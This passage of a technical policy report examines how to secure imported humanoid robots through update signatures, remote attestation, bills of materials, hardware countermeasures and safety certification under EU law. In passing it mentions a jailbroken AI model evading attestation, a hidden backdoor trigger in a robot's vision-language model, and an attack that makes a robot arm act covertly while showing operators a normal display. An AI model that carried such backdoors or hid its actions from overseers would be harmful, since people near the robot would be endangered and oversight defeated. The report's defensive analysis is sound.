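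Germany also reported a case in which one authority certified a maker's update procedures and another approved the vehicle, which made both assessment and enforcement difficult. It proposed that a single authority should handle both the certification and the approval. The UK objected that this would have large consequences for makers that work with several authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Allied countries that certify robots together would face the same problem, with more parties involved. The rules for each of a robot's other certificates determine whether an update invalidates it.

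### The Oslo bus tests

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras were not connected to the internet, so they couldn't send pictures out. But Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, for updates and diagnostics. This gave it access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory it could stop a bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive wireless updates.

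Ruter didn't report that Yutong had misused this access. ScandAsia describes it as legitimate access for maintenance, and EVMagz reports that Ruter stressed the danger was theoretical. About 850 Yutong buses operate in Norway, according to EVMagz, so a misused channel could disrupt public transport well beyond one bus. Unlike the hidden tunnel in Unitree's Go1, an update service can be something buyers know about and want, but what it can do still makes it dangerous.

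Yutong disputed the finding. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. This doesn't settle the matter, because Ruter was asking what the connection could reach, not what Yutong sends over it. It also matters which computer enforces the operator's approval. Yutong has a strong answer if the bus itself blocks any update without Ruter's consent. But if Yutong's server does the checking, Yutong or anyone who breaks into that server can skip it. Ruter also learned of flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. The platform's provider has since fixed them.

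In a September 2025 press release, Yutong Bus announced that its cybersecurity management system had EU certification and that dozens of its models had passed UN Regulation 155, the companion regulation on cybersecurity. This is compatible with Ruter's finding, because these rules mainly test whether a maker protects its systems from outsiders. A maker can do that well and still be able to stop every vehicle it has sold.

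VDL's approach isn't necessarily safer. Fortune (2025) also reports that its buses could not be updated over the air, so a mechanic has to visit each one to fix a security hole. Ruter chose to keep the Yutong buses' wireless connection but control it itself. The bus's critical systems have only one connection to the outside, so they are easy to cut off. Ruter is also adding firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they arrive. If an update is encrypted, however, Ruter may learn only that it is coming. Humanoids that depend on cloud planning are already tightly integrated and hard to isolate, and Ruter warns that the next generation of buses will be more so than today's.

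### Dividing the power to sign

A firewall can delay an update, but the bus or robot will still accept any update signed by the maker that gets through. The robot itself could instead require a signature from someone else. The table compares four rules, assuming that each party has a 5% chance of having its key stolen and a 5% chance of being unable to sign when needed, with all of these events independent. "State" could mean a government laboratory or a body that several allied governments trust.

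| Signatures the robot requires | Chance of forgery | Chance that a needed update is blocked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | 5% | 5% | Nobody else can stop a harmful update |
| Maker and operator | 0.25% | 9.8% | A hospital may sign without being able to check anything |
| Any two of maker, operator and state | 0.7% | 0.7% | The operator and state can install software that the maker never tested |
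| Maker, plus either operator or state | 0.5% | 5.2% | An urgent repair still has to wait for a second signature |

For the hospital robot, the last rule looks best. It reduces the chance of forgery by a factor of ten and hardly increases the chance of a blocked update. The maker's signature is still required because only the maker knows the whole design. The state can refuse to sign but can't install its own software, which matters in a building full of cameras and private conversations. Uptane can support this rule through an additional repository whose Targets role accepts a signature from either the hospital or the laboratory.

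The second signature adds much less protection if the parties aren't independent. If the laboratory belongs to the maker's government, that government could order both to sign. Chinese motor firmware would need a second signature from outside China for the rule to reassure a Japanese hospital, and an American customer of a European maker might want one from outside Europe. The second signer also needs enough time, source code and test equipment to find something wrong. Otherwise the second signature protects against a stolen key but not against a malicious maker.

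A hospital that can't examine software could still control when it arrives by running the director repository while the integrator runs the image repository. Neither could then change the robot's software alone. *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) describes additions to SUIT that let a device's operator control distribution and installation more precisely. The hospital would also have to guard the director's key, because any drive that does only partial verification would trust that key without checking the image repository. A hospital's server room is probably easier to break into than a robot maker's.

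All these arrangements depend on who holds the Root keys, because Root can replace the other keys and change the number of signatures required. If the integrator controls Root alone, it can remove the hospital's veto with one signed file. Sole control of the secure-boot key whose hash is in the chip's fuses would also let it remove the veto. A buyer who wants a lasting veto also needs a share in the Root and secure-boot keys, and a start-up rule that enforces it.

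Urgent repairs are the hardest case. If a rule let the maker act alone in an emergency, a thief with the maker's key could exploit it by declaring one. It would be safer to keep the state's laboratory on call around the clock and give the maker a separate emergency power that can only switch functions off, such as the robot's Wi-Fi setup. That power should not extend to the legs of a walking robot.

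Requiring the maker to sign updates becomes a problem if the maker goes bankrupt, loses its key or stops supporting the robot. The hospital could ask the maker to leave a sealed backup key and the source code with a third party, to be released only under agreed conditions. A similar problem arises when a government bars a foreign maker's new robots, because those already in use still need software fixes that only that maker can sign. The United States has dealt with this through a waiver for security updates.

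## Proving what software is running, and the limits set by untrusted hardware

A second signature controls which updates a robot may install, but it doesn't show the hospital what the robot is running now. The version number a robot reports is weak evidence, because an intruder who has replaced the software can make the robot report any number. *Remote attestation* provides better evidence. A security chip in the robot signs a record of the software the robot loaded, and another computer checks that record.

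### A challenge to the security chip

The chip is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small separate processor with private keys that other programs can use but not copy. At start-up, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash, called a *measurement*, to the chip. Secure boot would refuse to run an unapproved program at this point, whereas measurement only records it. The chip has too little memory for the whole list, so it folds each measurement into a register, using a hash function *H*:

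new value = *H*(old value, measurement).

Programs can add to the register but can't set it to a value of their choice, and only a restart clears it. A malicious program that an earlier stage has measured therefore can't erase its own entry. Once the hospital robot has started, the check takes five steps:

1. The checking computer sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the nonce together with the register's value. The robot returns this signature and the full list of measurements.
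3. The checking computer verifies the signature and the nonce. A recording of an earlier answer fails because it contains the wrong nonce.
4. It runs the listed measurements through the formula. If the result equals the signed value, nobody has removed or changed an entry.
5. It compares each measurement with a list of approved values.

The IETF named the roles in this exchange in a 2023 architecture. The robot is the *attester*, and the checking computer is the *verifier*. The *relying party*, here the hospital's fleet server, uses the result to decide whether to give the robot work. The *reference value provider* supplies the approved hashes, and the *endorser*, usually the chip's maker, vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

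One company can fill several of these roles. If the German integrator supplies the approved values and also runs the verifier, the hospital learns only that the integrator is satisfied with its own software. A laboratory that several allied governments trust could run the verifier instead and approve only versions it has examined. The verifier also needs a record of which chip is in which robot. Otherwise, a hijacked robot could forward the challenge to a clean one and return the clean robot's answer as its own.

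Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation*, tried this on a small wheeled robot running ROS 2. The robot had to pass the challenge before it could join the fleet's network. This added 314 milliseconds to its start-up, a negligible delay for a machine that starts once a shift. All four attack scenarios targeted the network, so the experiment measured how much attestation slows start-up but not how well it resists an attacker.

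After start-up, Gonzales and colleagues used a separate method. The controller randomly varied the timing of its velocity commands, and the robot checked whether the pattern arrived intact, since a computer that intercepts and alters commands disturbs the pattern. They report that this exposed every interception. But the check covers the last 250 commands, or five seconds, so a robot might carry out many false commands before the alarm. The working system must also have differed from the description, because the stated settings are inconsistent. Commands were 20 milliseconds apart and the random variation had a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which would make about one interval in six negative.

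### An hour after start-up

Suppose the hospital robot passes attestation at 8:00. At 8:20 an intruder exploits a fault in its Wi-Fi setup program and takes over that program's memory. No new file has loaded, so the register keeps its value, and the robot passes again at 9:00. A jailbroken AI model would pass too, because the attack changes the model's behavior without changing its weights file.

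Linux can also measure every program that starts later, which would catch an intruder who brings in tools as files. But this produces a long list of measurements, and any legitimate change that the verifier doesn't yet know about looks suspicious. A robot that fails a check should therefore lose its tasks and its access to patient data, but keep power to its legs.

A robot can also send false reports when its files are correct. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) made a robot arm carry out unauthorized actions while the operator's display showed the normal task. The official ROS 2 files stayed unchanged, so a verifier that measured only those files would have approved the robot. The researchers assumed that the people checking the robot had no sensor of their own, which would be false if a camera on the wall were wired to the hospital's server.

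### What is inside an approved program

A matching hash identifies a program but doesn't describe its contents. A *software bill of materials* lists a product's components with their versions and suppliers, so that a buyer can look them up in databases of known flaws. When Mayoral-Vilches examined a Unitree G1 robot in 2025, it was using a release of ROS 2 whose support had ended in May 2023, and its messaging software was at least three releases behind. He had to copy the robot's file system to learn this, but with a bill of materials a hospital could have found out before buying.

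An outdated component isn't always exploitable. One weakness on his list for the G1's main processor applies only if the robot has an affected version of the bootloader. The maker also writes the component list and can leave something out. An honest list for the Go1 would have included CloudSail, which a buyer could then have asked about, but a maker that wanted a secret tunnel would have omitted it.

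Ready-made software packages from strangers are another reason to ask for a list. Shen and colleagues counted 74.7 million downloads of such packages for ROS. Some 4,400 packages from outside the main verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million of those downloads. They stress that this doesn't make those packages malicious.

A *model bill of materials* does the same for an AI model, listing the base model, the hash of the weights, the training data, any later training and the tests. For the hospital robot, it could show that the German integrator had retrained the American model on video from other hospitals. It probably wouldn't show a hidden trigger like the one in *BadVLA*, because whoever planted the trigger is unlikely to list it.

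Another record can show whether a finished program was built from the stated source code. Compiling the same code twice often gives two different files, because the compiler inserts the time or processes files in a different order. A *reproducible build* removes such differences, so anyone with the source and the same tools gets a file with the same hash. The integrator could show its source in confidence to one laboratory, which would compile it and publish only whether the files matched. This would expose an infected build server, but not malicious code in the source unless the laboratory also read the source, which takes far longer.

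The method is much less effective for AI models. Computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The thousands of processor cores that train a model don't always finish in the same order, so a laboratory usually can't repeat the training exactly. It can usually repeat the conversion of the finished weights for the robot's chip.

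A *public log* helps expose a special version that the maker sends to only one customer. The log's operator arranges the hashes of all releases in a tree and signs the top hash, and robots install only releases that come with proof of being in the tree. For a log of a million releases, that proof needs about 20 hashes. The maker could still send a malicious version to one Japanese hospital, but doing so would leave a permanent public trace. Somebody has to look for such traces, and independent witnesses have to sign the same top hash so that the operator can't show different logs to different people.

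| Record | What the hospital learns | What an allied government's laboratory could check | What the maker can keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Whether the loaded software matches approved values | Which version each robot has loaded | Source code and weights |
| Software bill of materials | Which listed components have known flaws | Which countries the components come from | Source code |
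| Model bill of materials | Which model and version it is using | Where the training data came from | Weights and the data themselves |
| Reproducible build | That a laboratory obtained the same file | What the source code does | Source code, from everyone except the laboratory |
| Public log | Whether its release is on the public record | The full history of releases | Everything except hashes, names and dates |

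Attackers can also use these records, because a collection of attestation results shows which robots still run a vulnerable version. The hospital should therefore keep its own results private.

### Who supplies the H2 Plus

All this evidence depends on a trusted chip that measures software as it loads. The main computer's security chip doesn't measure the firmware in the motor drives. A drive could produce its own attestation, but the motor maker would then be the endorser of its own hardware. This limits what a trusted integration layer can do for an imported robot. NVIDIA's reference humanoid, which is built on Unitree's H2 Plus, is a real case for testing that limit.

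| Part | Supplier | Could it act outside the layer's control? |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI computer (Jetson Thor), AI models and middleware | NVIDIA | This is where the trusted software runs |
| "Platform" computer with an Intel processor | Unitree | Yes, if commands to the joints pass through it |
| 31 joint motors and their drives | Unitree | Yes |
| Two hands with 22 active joints each | Sharpa | Yes |
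| Battery and its controller | Sold with the robot, controller's maker not named | Yes, it can cut the power or mishandle charging |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios | Built into the robot, maker not named | Yes, if they connect to the platform computer |

The platform computer is easy to overlook because NVIDIA's announcement describes its own computer as the robot's brain. Unitree's specification for the H2 Plus lists an Intel Core i5 for "Platform Functions" and a Core i7 for the user's own programs, with the NVIDIA module under accessories. Unitree lists the same two Intel computers for the EDU version of the ordinary H2, so NVIDIA's module seems to add to Unitree's electronics rather than replace them.

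Neither company specifies the platform functions in its description. According to Weston Robot, the computer that controls movement on an earlier Unitree humanoid, the H1-2, is off limits to buyers. AgiBot, another Chinese maker, forbids buyers to run their own programs on its movement computer, citing safety. This concern is sensible because a badly timed program could make the robot fall, but such restrictions also leave buyers knowing least about the computer closest to the motors.

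In June 2026, anonymous NVIDIA executives told Nellis of Reuters that updates for the robot's subsystems will have to pass through NVIDIA's chip, which can check that they are authentic. They also said that secure boot and confidential computing, which encrypts a program's data while it is in use, would keep malicious code off the robot and stop sensitive data from leaving without permission. In its announcement, NVIDIA promises only that researchers keep control of their data, telemetry and logs. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and Unitree release H2 Plus reference design for humanoid robots* (2026) mentions NVIDIA's "security requirements" without listing them.

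The checkpoint for updates works only if every update must pass through it. The H2 Plus has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and wireless updates. On the smaller G1, Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree's update program kept its own connection open to an outside server. If the H2 Plus's platform computer can do the same, an update could bypass NVIDIA's chip. And if the check only verifies Unitree's signature, a harmful update from Unitree would pass it. A buyer should ask for a wiring diagram that shows which computer the radios and the motor bus connect to.

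Not everyone considers NVIDIA's part the trustworthy one. Taiwan's TechNews reports that critics in China said the partnership could leak Chinese technology and data. Notebookcheck reports that China's internet regulator had earlier asked NVIDIA to explain possible security risks in its chips, and that NVIDIA denied having any backdoors.

### Countermeasures, part by part

| Part | Replacement | Firmware inspection | Network filtering | Independent sensors | Physical power cut |
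|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform computer | Possible, but may need a new balance controller | Useful but incomplete | Blocks orders from outside | Reveal movements that nobody commanded | Stops it, but the robot may fall |
| Motor drives | Expensive, with 31 joints | Difficult, and needed for every batch | No help against a timer | Detect a wrong movement once it has begun | Limits the harm |
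| Hands | Easier, since the hands are an optional part | Difficult | No help against a timer | A force sensor at the wrist can detect a crushing grip | May drop the load |
| Battery controller | Possible if the robot accepts another battery | Difficult | Little help | Temperature and voltage meters can detect bad charging | Can't stop a fire inside the battery |
| Radios | Fairly easy | Difficult | Strong on the hospital's Wi-Fi, useless against a hidden modem | A separate receiver can detect unexpected signals | Ends transmission |

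Inspection can reveal a good deal about the software on the platform computer. Mayoral-Vilches mapped 22 services on the G1, helped by the 12,847 internal names that Unitree had left in the main management program, but he couldn't fully decode the configuration files. A maker with something to hide would remove such names.

Inspecting motor drives is harder because many chips block attempts to read their firmware, and finding one drive unaltered is little evidence that the next one is. If a maker had altered 1% of its drives, an inspector who tested 100 at random would have a 63% chance of finding an altered one, and would need to test about 300 for a 95% chance. Random testing at the factory would miss an alteration made only to the drives for one customer.

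Independent sensors can cut the power only after a wrong movement has started, and a humanoid's arm is fast. Unitree gives a peak arm torque of 120 newton-metres and an arm length of 0.69 metres. If the arm weighed 4 kilograms, spread evenly along its length, full torque would bring the hand to nearly 4 metres per second in 30 milliseconds, roughly the time that a sensor and a relay might need to cut the power. A real arm would be slower, since this estimate ignores the motor's inertia and top speed. Even so, the power cut would mainly prevent a second blow. A circuit that limits the electrical power available to each arm would also weaken the first blow, though the arm could then lift less.

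The H2's own emergency stop is less independent than a power cut. According to MyBotShop's distributor guide, *Unitree H2 · Full-Size Humanoid*, it puts the robot into a damping mode in which it lowers itself to the ground under control. That is much better than a fall, but it probably relies on the drives, which are among the parts in doubt. An integrator could fit relays that disconnect each motor from its drive and join the motor's windings together. A turning motor then brakes itself without any software, so the robot would sink instead of dropping. At least each leg joint would need its own relay circuit, and space inside a humanoid's legs is tight.

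### Spying, sabotage and loss of supply

A trusted layer helps most against spying, because stolen data has to leave the robot. It is disputed whether any spying occurs. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* reports that Unitree says it doesn't collect private or sensitive data without authorization, and that no independent audit has settled the matter. Either way, if the integrator removes Unitree's radios, connects the cameras only to the trusted computer and sends all traffic through a hospital server with a short list of allowed destinations, the robot's other parts have few ways to send data out.

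Data can still leave by some routes. A channel limited to 1,000 bits a second carries about 11 megabytes a day, which is enough for floor plans and transcripts of many hours of conversation. Limiting how much data leaves is therefore a poor substitute for controlling where it goes. The platform computer could also store data until the robot goes back for repair, so the hospital should wipe the storage or keep it when returning a robot.

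How well the layer protects against sabotage depends on how the order arrives. The layer can block an order sent over the internet, and requiring a second signature can stop a harmful update. It can't block drive firmware that was harmful on delivery and is triggered by a certain date or pattern of movement, because the command gate sits above the drives.

Loss of supply calls for different measures, because a maker can stop selling parts, go bankrupt or lose access to a market without changing the robot's software. Spare parts help for a while. Suppose a group of hospitals has 20 such robots and 2% of their 620 joint drives fail each year. Over five years it would need about 62 replacements, and a stock of 75 would be enough with a probability of about 95%. This estimate would not hold if a design fault wore out all the knees at once.

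One way software can help with supply is by making it easier to change the robot's body. At an event in Berlin in October 2026, NVIDIA extended its robot platform to more industrial partners. One of them, Agile Robots of Munich, plans to offer a reference humanoid with the same NVIDIA computer and models in early 2027, according to *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026). A hospital group that had built its tasks and checks on that platform could move much of its software to the German robot, although the balance controller and the gate's limits would need new work. The group would then depend more heavily on NVIDIA, an American company, for its computer, models and middleware.

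### Secure it or replace it

The best argument for securing imported hardware is that attackers got into Unitree's robots through Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and cloud services, all of which a trusted layer can close off or control. None of the published disclosures describes malicious firmware in a motor drive. Domestic robots need the layer too, since strangers could also steer the American-made Vision 60, so money spent on it isn't wasted if the buyer later changes the body. Waiting for replacements could also hold up research. Stanford and ETH Zurich are among the institutions that plan to use the NVIDIA and Unitree robot, and Chinese analysts in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) warn that American limits could slow American research. That article is from Chinese state media, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but alternatives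 are in short supply.

Supporters of replacing the hardware can answer that the absence of a known attack is weak evidence of safety when hardly anyone has inspected the part. They also don't have to assume that the maker is dishonest today. At a US House hearing that CyberScoop covered, Representative James Walkinshaw argued that Chinese law enlists private companies to serve the state, so a company could later be ordered to do something it would never have chosen to do. Thousands of robots run the same firmware, so they could all fail on the same day. The countermeasures are also numerous, and an integrator that has changed the radios, the platform computer, the battery controller and 31 drives has rebuilt most of the robot's electronics and may find it cheaper to buy a different robot. The United States has already decided in favour of replacement for new models, with the ban that the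 Associated Press reported in July.

The case for replacing the robot is stronger where one wrong movement could kill someone or where many robots failing at once would stop an essential service. Securing it makes more sense in a research laboratory, where it can work behind a barrier with a support harness and at most a few machines could be lost. An H2 Plus with its radios removed and its network traffic filtered looks acceptable there, but not yet next to a patient, because the countermeasures against a bad motor drive act too late to protect someone within reach of the arm.

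An integrator can, however, import the parts that run no software, such as gears, bearings, frames and motor windings, and fit drive electronics from a supplier it trusts. For the invented hospital robot, whose only Chinese parts are the motors, joints and drives, the German company would have to develop and test new drives for every joint. It would still need a second source or a stock of spares for the mechanical parts, but it could then measure and update the firmware in each joint under its own keys.

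## What existing safety and security certificates cover

Most hospitals couldn't inspect a robot's drives or integration layer themselves, so they have to rely on certificates. DJI listed three security certifications for the Romo, a robot vacuum whose servers let one customer steer about 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people. The certificates may have been accurate, because an assessor can examine a device thoroughly without testing the permission checks on its maker's servers.

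### What a certificate asserts

A certificate is an assessor's statement that a named version of a product, for a stated use, met a particular standard on a particular date. For example, a testing company might confirm in March 2027 that version 6 of the hospital robot's command gate meets ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, on a robot that carries boxes of up to 10 kilograms. The certificate wouldn't cover version 7, a robot that lifts patients, or the AI model whose commands the gate checks. It also couldn't reflect an attack that researchers discover in April. A hospital that uses attestation could at least check whether each robot still runs the certified version.

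It matters who does the assessment. In a *self-declaration*, the maker tests the product itself and signs for the result. In an *inspection*, an inspector examines a design, product or set of documents and reports the findings. The inspector may be independent or work for a company with an interest in the product. In *third-party certification*, a body independent of both maker and buyer evaluates the product and issues a certificate, which it can later withdraw.

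The maker of a machine sold in Europe applies the CE mark itself. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, an identification number follows the mark if an outside body took part in the assessment. If a robot's CE mark has no number, buyers have only the maker's assurance that the robot complies.

### How often a safety function may fail

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, and ISO 13849 applies similar ideas to machinery. Both set limits on *dangerous failures*, which leave a safety function unable to work when needed. IEC 61508 grades functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and SIL 3 allows fewer than one per ten million. Levels d and e in ISO 13849 have the same upper limits as SIL 2 and SIL 3, respectively.

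Suppose the hospital robot has to stop when a person comes too close. The sensor fails dangerously 0.3 times per million hours and the safety processor 0.05 times. Each of the robot's 31 drives fails to cut its torque 0.01 times. If the stop needs all of these parts, the rates add up:

0.3 + 0.05 + 31 × 0.01 = 0.66 per million hours.

The function can therefore reach SIL 2 but not SIL 3, although the processor alone is good enough for SIL 3. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year, about three robots a year would lose the function. This would injure someone only if they were in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

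These failure rates describe parts that break at random. A programming error is present from the first day, so the standards require disciplined design, review and testing for software. Attacks aren't random either, and an attacker can cause the same failure in every robot at once.

### Matching the standards to the eight properties

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for securing industrial control systems. It covers how a maker develops its products, what each component must be able to do, and how an operator divides a network into zones. Its security levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attackers with extensive resources, so a certificate that omits the level is hard to interpret.

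ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in one part and its installation in another. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. But BSI points out that the standard doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't address industrial sites.

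A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. Work on it began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the work. The text had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. According to ISO, the standard covers only industrial environments, defined as workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access. A hospital storeroom might qualify, but a corridor with patients and visitors almost certainly wouldn't. A planned second part will cover installing the robots for particular uses.

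| Property | Closest existing requirements | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorized commands | IEC 62443, on identity and access | An authorized AI model that asks for the wrong thing |
| Only approved software | IEC 62443, on software integrity and updates | A harmful update with the maker's valid signature |
| Isolation of faults | IEC 61508, on keeping safety functions independent; IEC 62443, on zones | The maker's cloud service, if the assessment leaves it out |
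| Bounded movement | ISO 13849 and ISO 10218:2025 | Balancing robots among the public |
| Response in time | IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, for safety functions | Deadlines of models and planners outside those functions |
| Control over data leaving the robot | IEC 62443, in part | Data that the maker collects on purpose |
| Verifiable state | IEC 62443, in part | Evidence that an outsider can check, especially for drive firmware |
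| Safe stopping and recovery | ISO 13849 and ISO 10218:2025 for stopping, IEC 62443 for restoring software | A safe stop for a robot that falls without power |

### Why learned behaviour fits badly

Suppose the robot recognizes people with a neural network that misses one person in 10,000. If the robot meets 20 people an hour, it will miss someone every 500 hours on average, or 2,000 times per million hours. That is about 3,000 times the failure rate of the hardware in the earlier example, even though no part has broken. A separate distance sensor that doesn't need to recognize anything could catch most of these cases, which is the usual argument for keeping safety functions simple.

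Testing can't easily close the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once per million hours, the maker needs about three million hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running around the clock would need about four months to run that long, and the maker would have to start again with each new version of the network.

Standards for AI are much less mature. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes ways to use AI in safety functions, but as a technical report it offers guidance rather than requirements to certify against. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation. In April 2026, ISO also began studying a working draft on the quality, security and privacy of the data used to train and test humanoid robots, though good data doesn't establish how the finished robot will behave. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore report that more than 140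 industry representatives at a July 2025 workshop in Singapore identified certification and procurement standards among the five main gaps.

### The Machinery Regulation

Three EU laws would apply to the German integrator if it sold the same robot in Europe. The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It exempts machines built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. For other machines, several of its requirements concern software:

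- The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on, and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- It must record changes to its software or settings, and the log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.
- Its controls must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard.
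- A lost network connection must not create a hazard.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and records of its software's safety decisions must last a year.

The requirement to show the installed software comes close to verifiable state, but it doesn't include attestation. The regulation also requires an emergency stop to work "without creating additional risks". A humanoid that collapses onto a person beside it when the emergency stop is used would not meet this requirement.

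The European Union lets makers assess their own machines for the CE mark unless the machines are on a list of riskier categories. Humanoids aren't on the list, but safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" are, so a *notified body*, an outside assessor that an EU country has authorized, must assess those functions. The body can examine a sample, approve the maker's whole quality system or check each unit. For a complete machine, it assesses only the systems that perform them.

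If the command gate is ordinary code, the integrator can declare the whole robot safe without an outside assessor. If the gate uses a neural network to recognize people, a notified body may have to assess it. The movement model, the least predictable part of the robot, apparently needs no outside assessor as long as it performs no safety function. These rules give makers a good reason to keep machine learning out of the gate, but also leave them as the only judges of everything the gate can't catch, such as delivering the wrong medicine.

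It is still unclear what "self-evolving" means. Most AI models stop learning before they go on sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that what a system can do matters under the regulation, not only when it learns, so a model with fixed weights might still count. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the compliance software company IBF Solutions, reports that the drafters of the official guide hadn't agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions as of November 2026, about ten weeks before the law applies. The official guide won't be legally binding in any case.

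The security requirements have been more contentious. Industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone them, and CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the standards will arrive too late for companies to use. The groups put the cost at over €1 million per platform design, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. European trade unions replied that the dangers of remote access are not new, and that companies that hadn't prepared by now wouldn't use the extra time. The robot cases mostly support the unions, because makers don't need a new standard to avoid flaws such as giving every robot the same password.

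The Commission sided with the unions on the January date. Draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that in April it foresaw no delay, and give October 2026 as the target for publishing EN 50742, the European standard on protecting machines against corruption. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the changes lawmakers made in July, none of which moves the January date.

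### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all products with software that connect to a device or network. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, almost 11 months after the Machinery Regulation. The maker must sell the product without known exploitable flaws, protect it against unauthorized access, limit the data the product processes to what its purpose requires, and list its software components. The maker must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The duty to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting started in September 2026.

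The act fills some of the gaps in the table. It counts the maker's own cloud service as part of the product if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, so it would cover the missing permission checks at DJI and SharkNinja. It is less clear how far the act would cover an AI model that another company runs in its own data centre.

Most makers can again assess their own products, and complete robots aren't on the act's list of especially important products, though operating systems and hypervisors are. A company that sells an embodied operating system separately can assess it itself only if it fully follows recognized standards, while a company that sells a hypervisor always needs an outside assessor. Including the same hypervisor in a finished robot doesn't automatically put the robot in that category.

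### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, the AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Under the original plan, a robot with high-risk AI would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents.

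EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, expects this to spare manufacturers a second assessment, but notes that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation could apply for about 18 months without these detailed AI requirements.

It is also uncertain which AI the new requirements will cover. The July amendment defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, "or the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" people or property. The movement model's purpose is to fetch boxes, so it doesn't meet the first part of the definition. It could meet the second because a bad movement can injure someone, but the integrator could argue that the gate prevents this. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. If that condition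 still applies, none of the new requirements would apply to a robot that its maker is allowed to assess.

### NVIDIA Halos on the way to a certificate

NVIDIA sells Halos as a robot safety system that includes the IGX Thor computer and the Halos Core operating system. NVIDIA states that two German testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, confirmed compliance with the relevant standards for cars and robots. *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* (James, 2026) lists IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 among them. Much of the evidence comes from work on cars, which by NVIDIA's count produced more than 30 certificates and assessment reports. NVIDIA doesn't specify in its announcement which robot components and versions they cover, which a buyer would need to know.

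NVIDIA calls the chip's separate safety processor "SIL 3 capable", which means that a maker could use it in a SIL 3 function. But as the earlier example showed, the sensor and the drives can still limit the whole function to SIL 2.

TÜV Rheinland also inspected a safety concept for autonomous forklifts that load trailers. Cameras in the building monitor the loading area, and the system switches off the forklift's own safety sensing inside the trailer while nobody is nearby. It switches the sensing back on if a person enters or a camera's view deteriorates. Inspectors can confirm from the concept that this logic is sound, but each warehouse would still have to show that its cameras have no blind spots and that the signal to restore sensing arrives in time.

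A robot maker that builds on Halos can then have NVIDIA's inspection lab check whether it has integrated the Halos parts correctly. The lab issues an inspection certificate and a report. The maker takes these to an outside certification company, such as TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which makes the final decision. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes the lab's documents as supporting evidence for that decision. The American company Agility is following this route with its humanoid robot Digit, which will use IGX Thor and Halos in its system for detecting people.

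The lab's accreditation is narrower than its name suggests. The *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) from ANAB, the American board that accredited the lab, lists the inspections permitted as of June 2025. For IGX, inspectors review documents to see whether a product meets NVIDIA's own application note, which draws on IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. The listed methods don't include tests on the robot. The cybersecurity entries all concern vehicles, and the list includes neither IEC 62443 nor ISO 10218. A later version may have added them, since NVIDIA now says the lab inspects cybersecurity in robots too, so a customer should ask for the current list. The accreditation expires on 2 January 2027 unless the board renews it.

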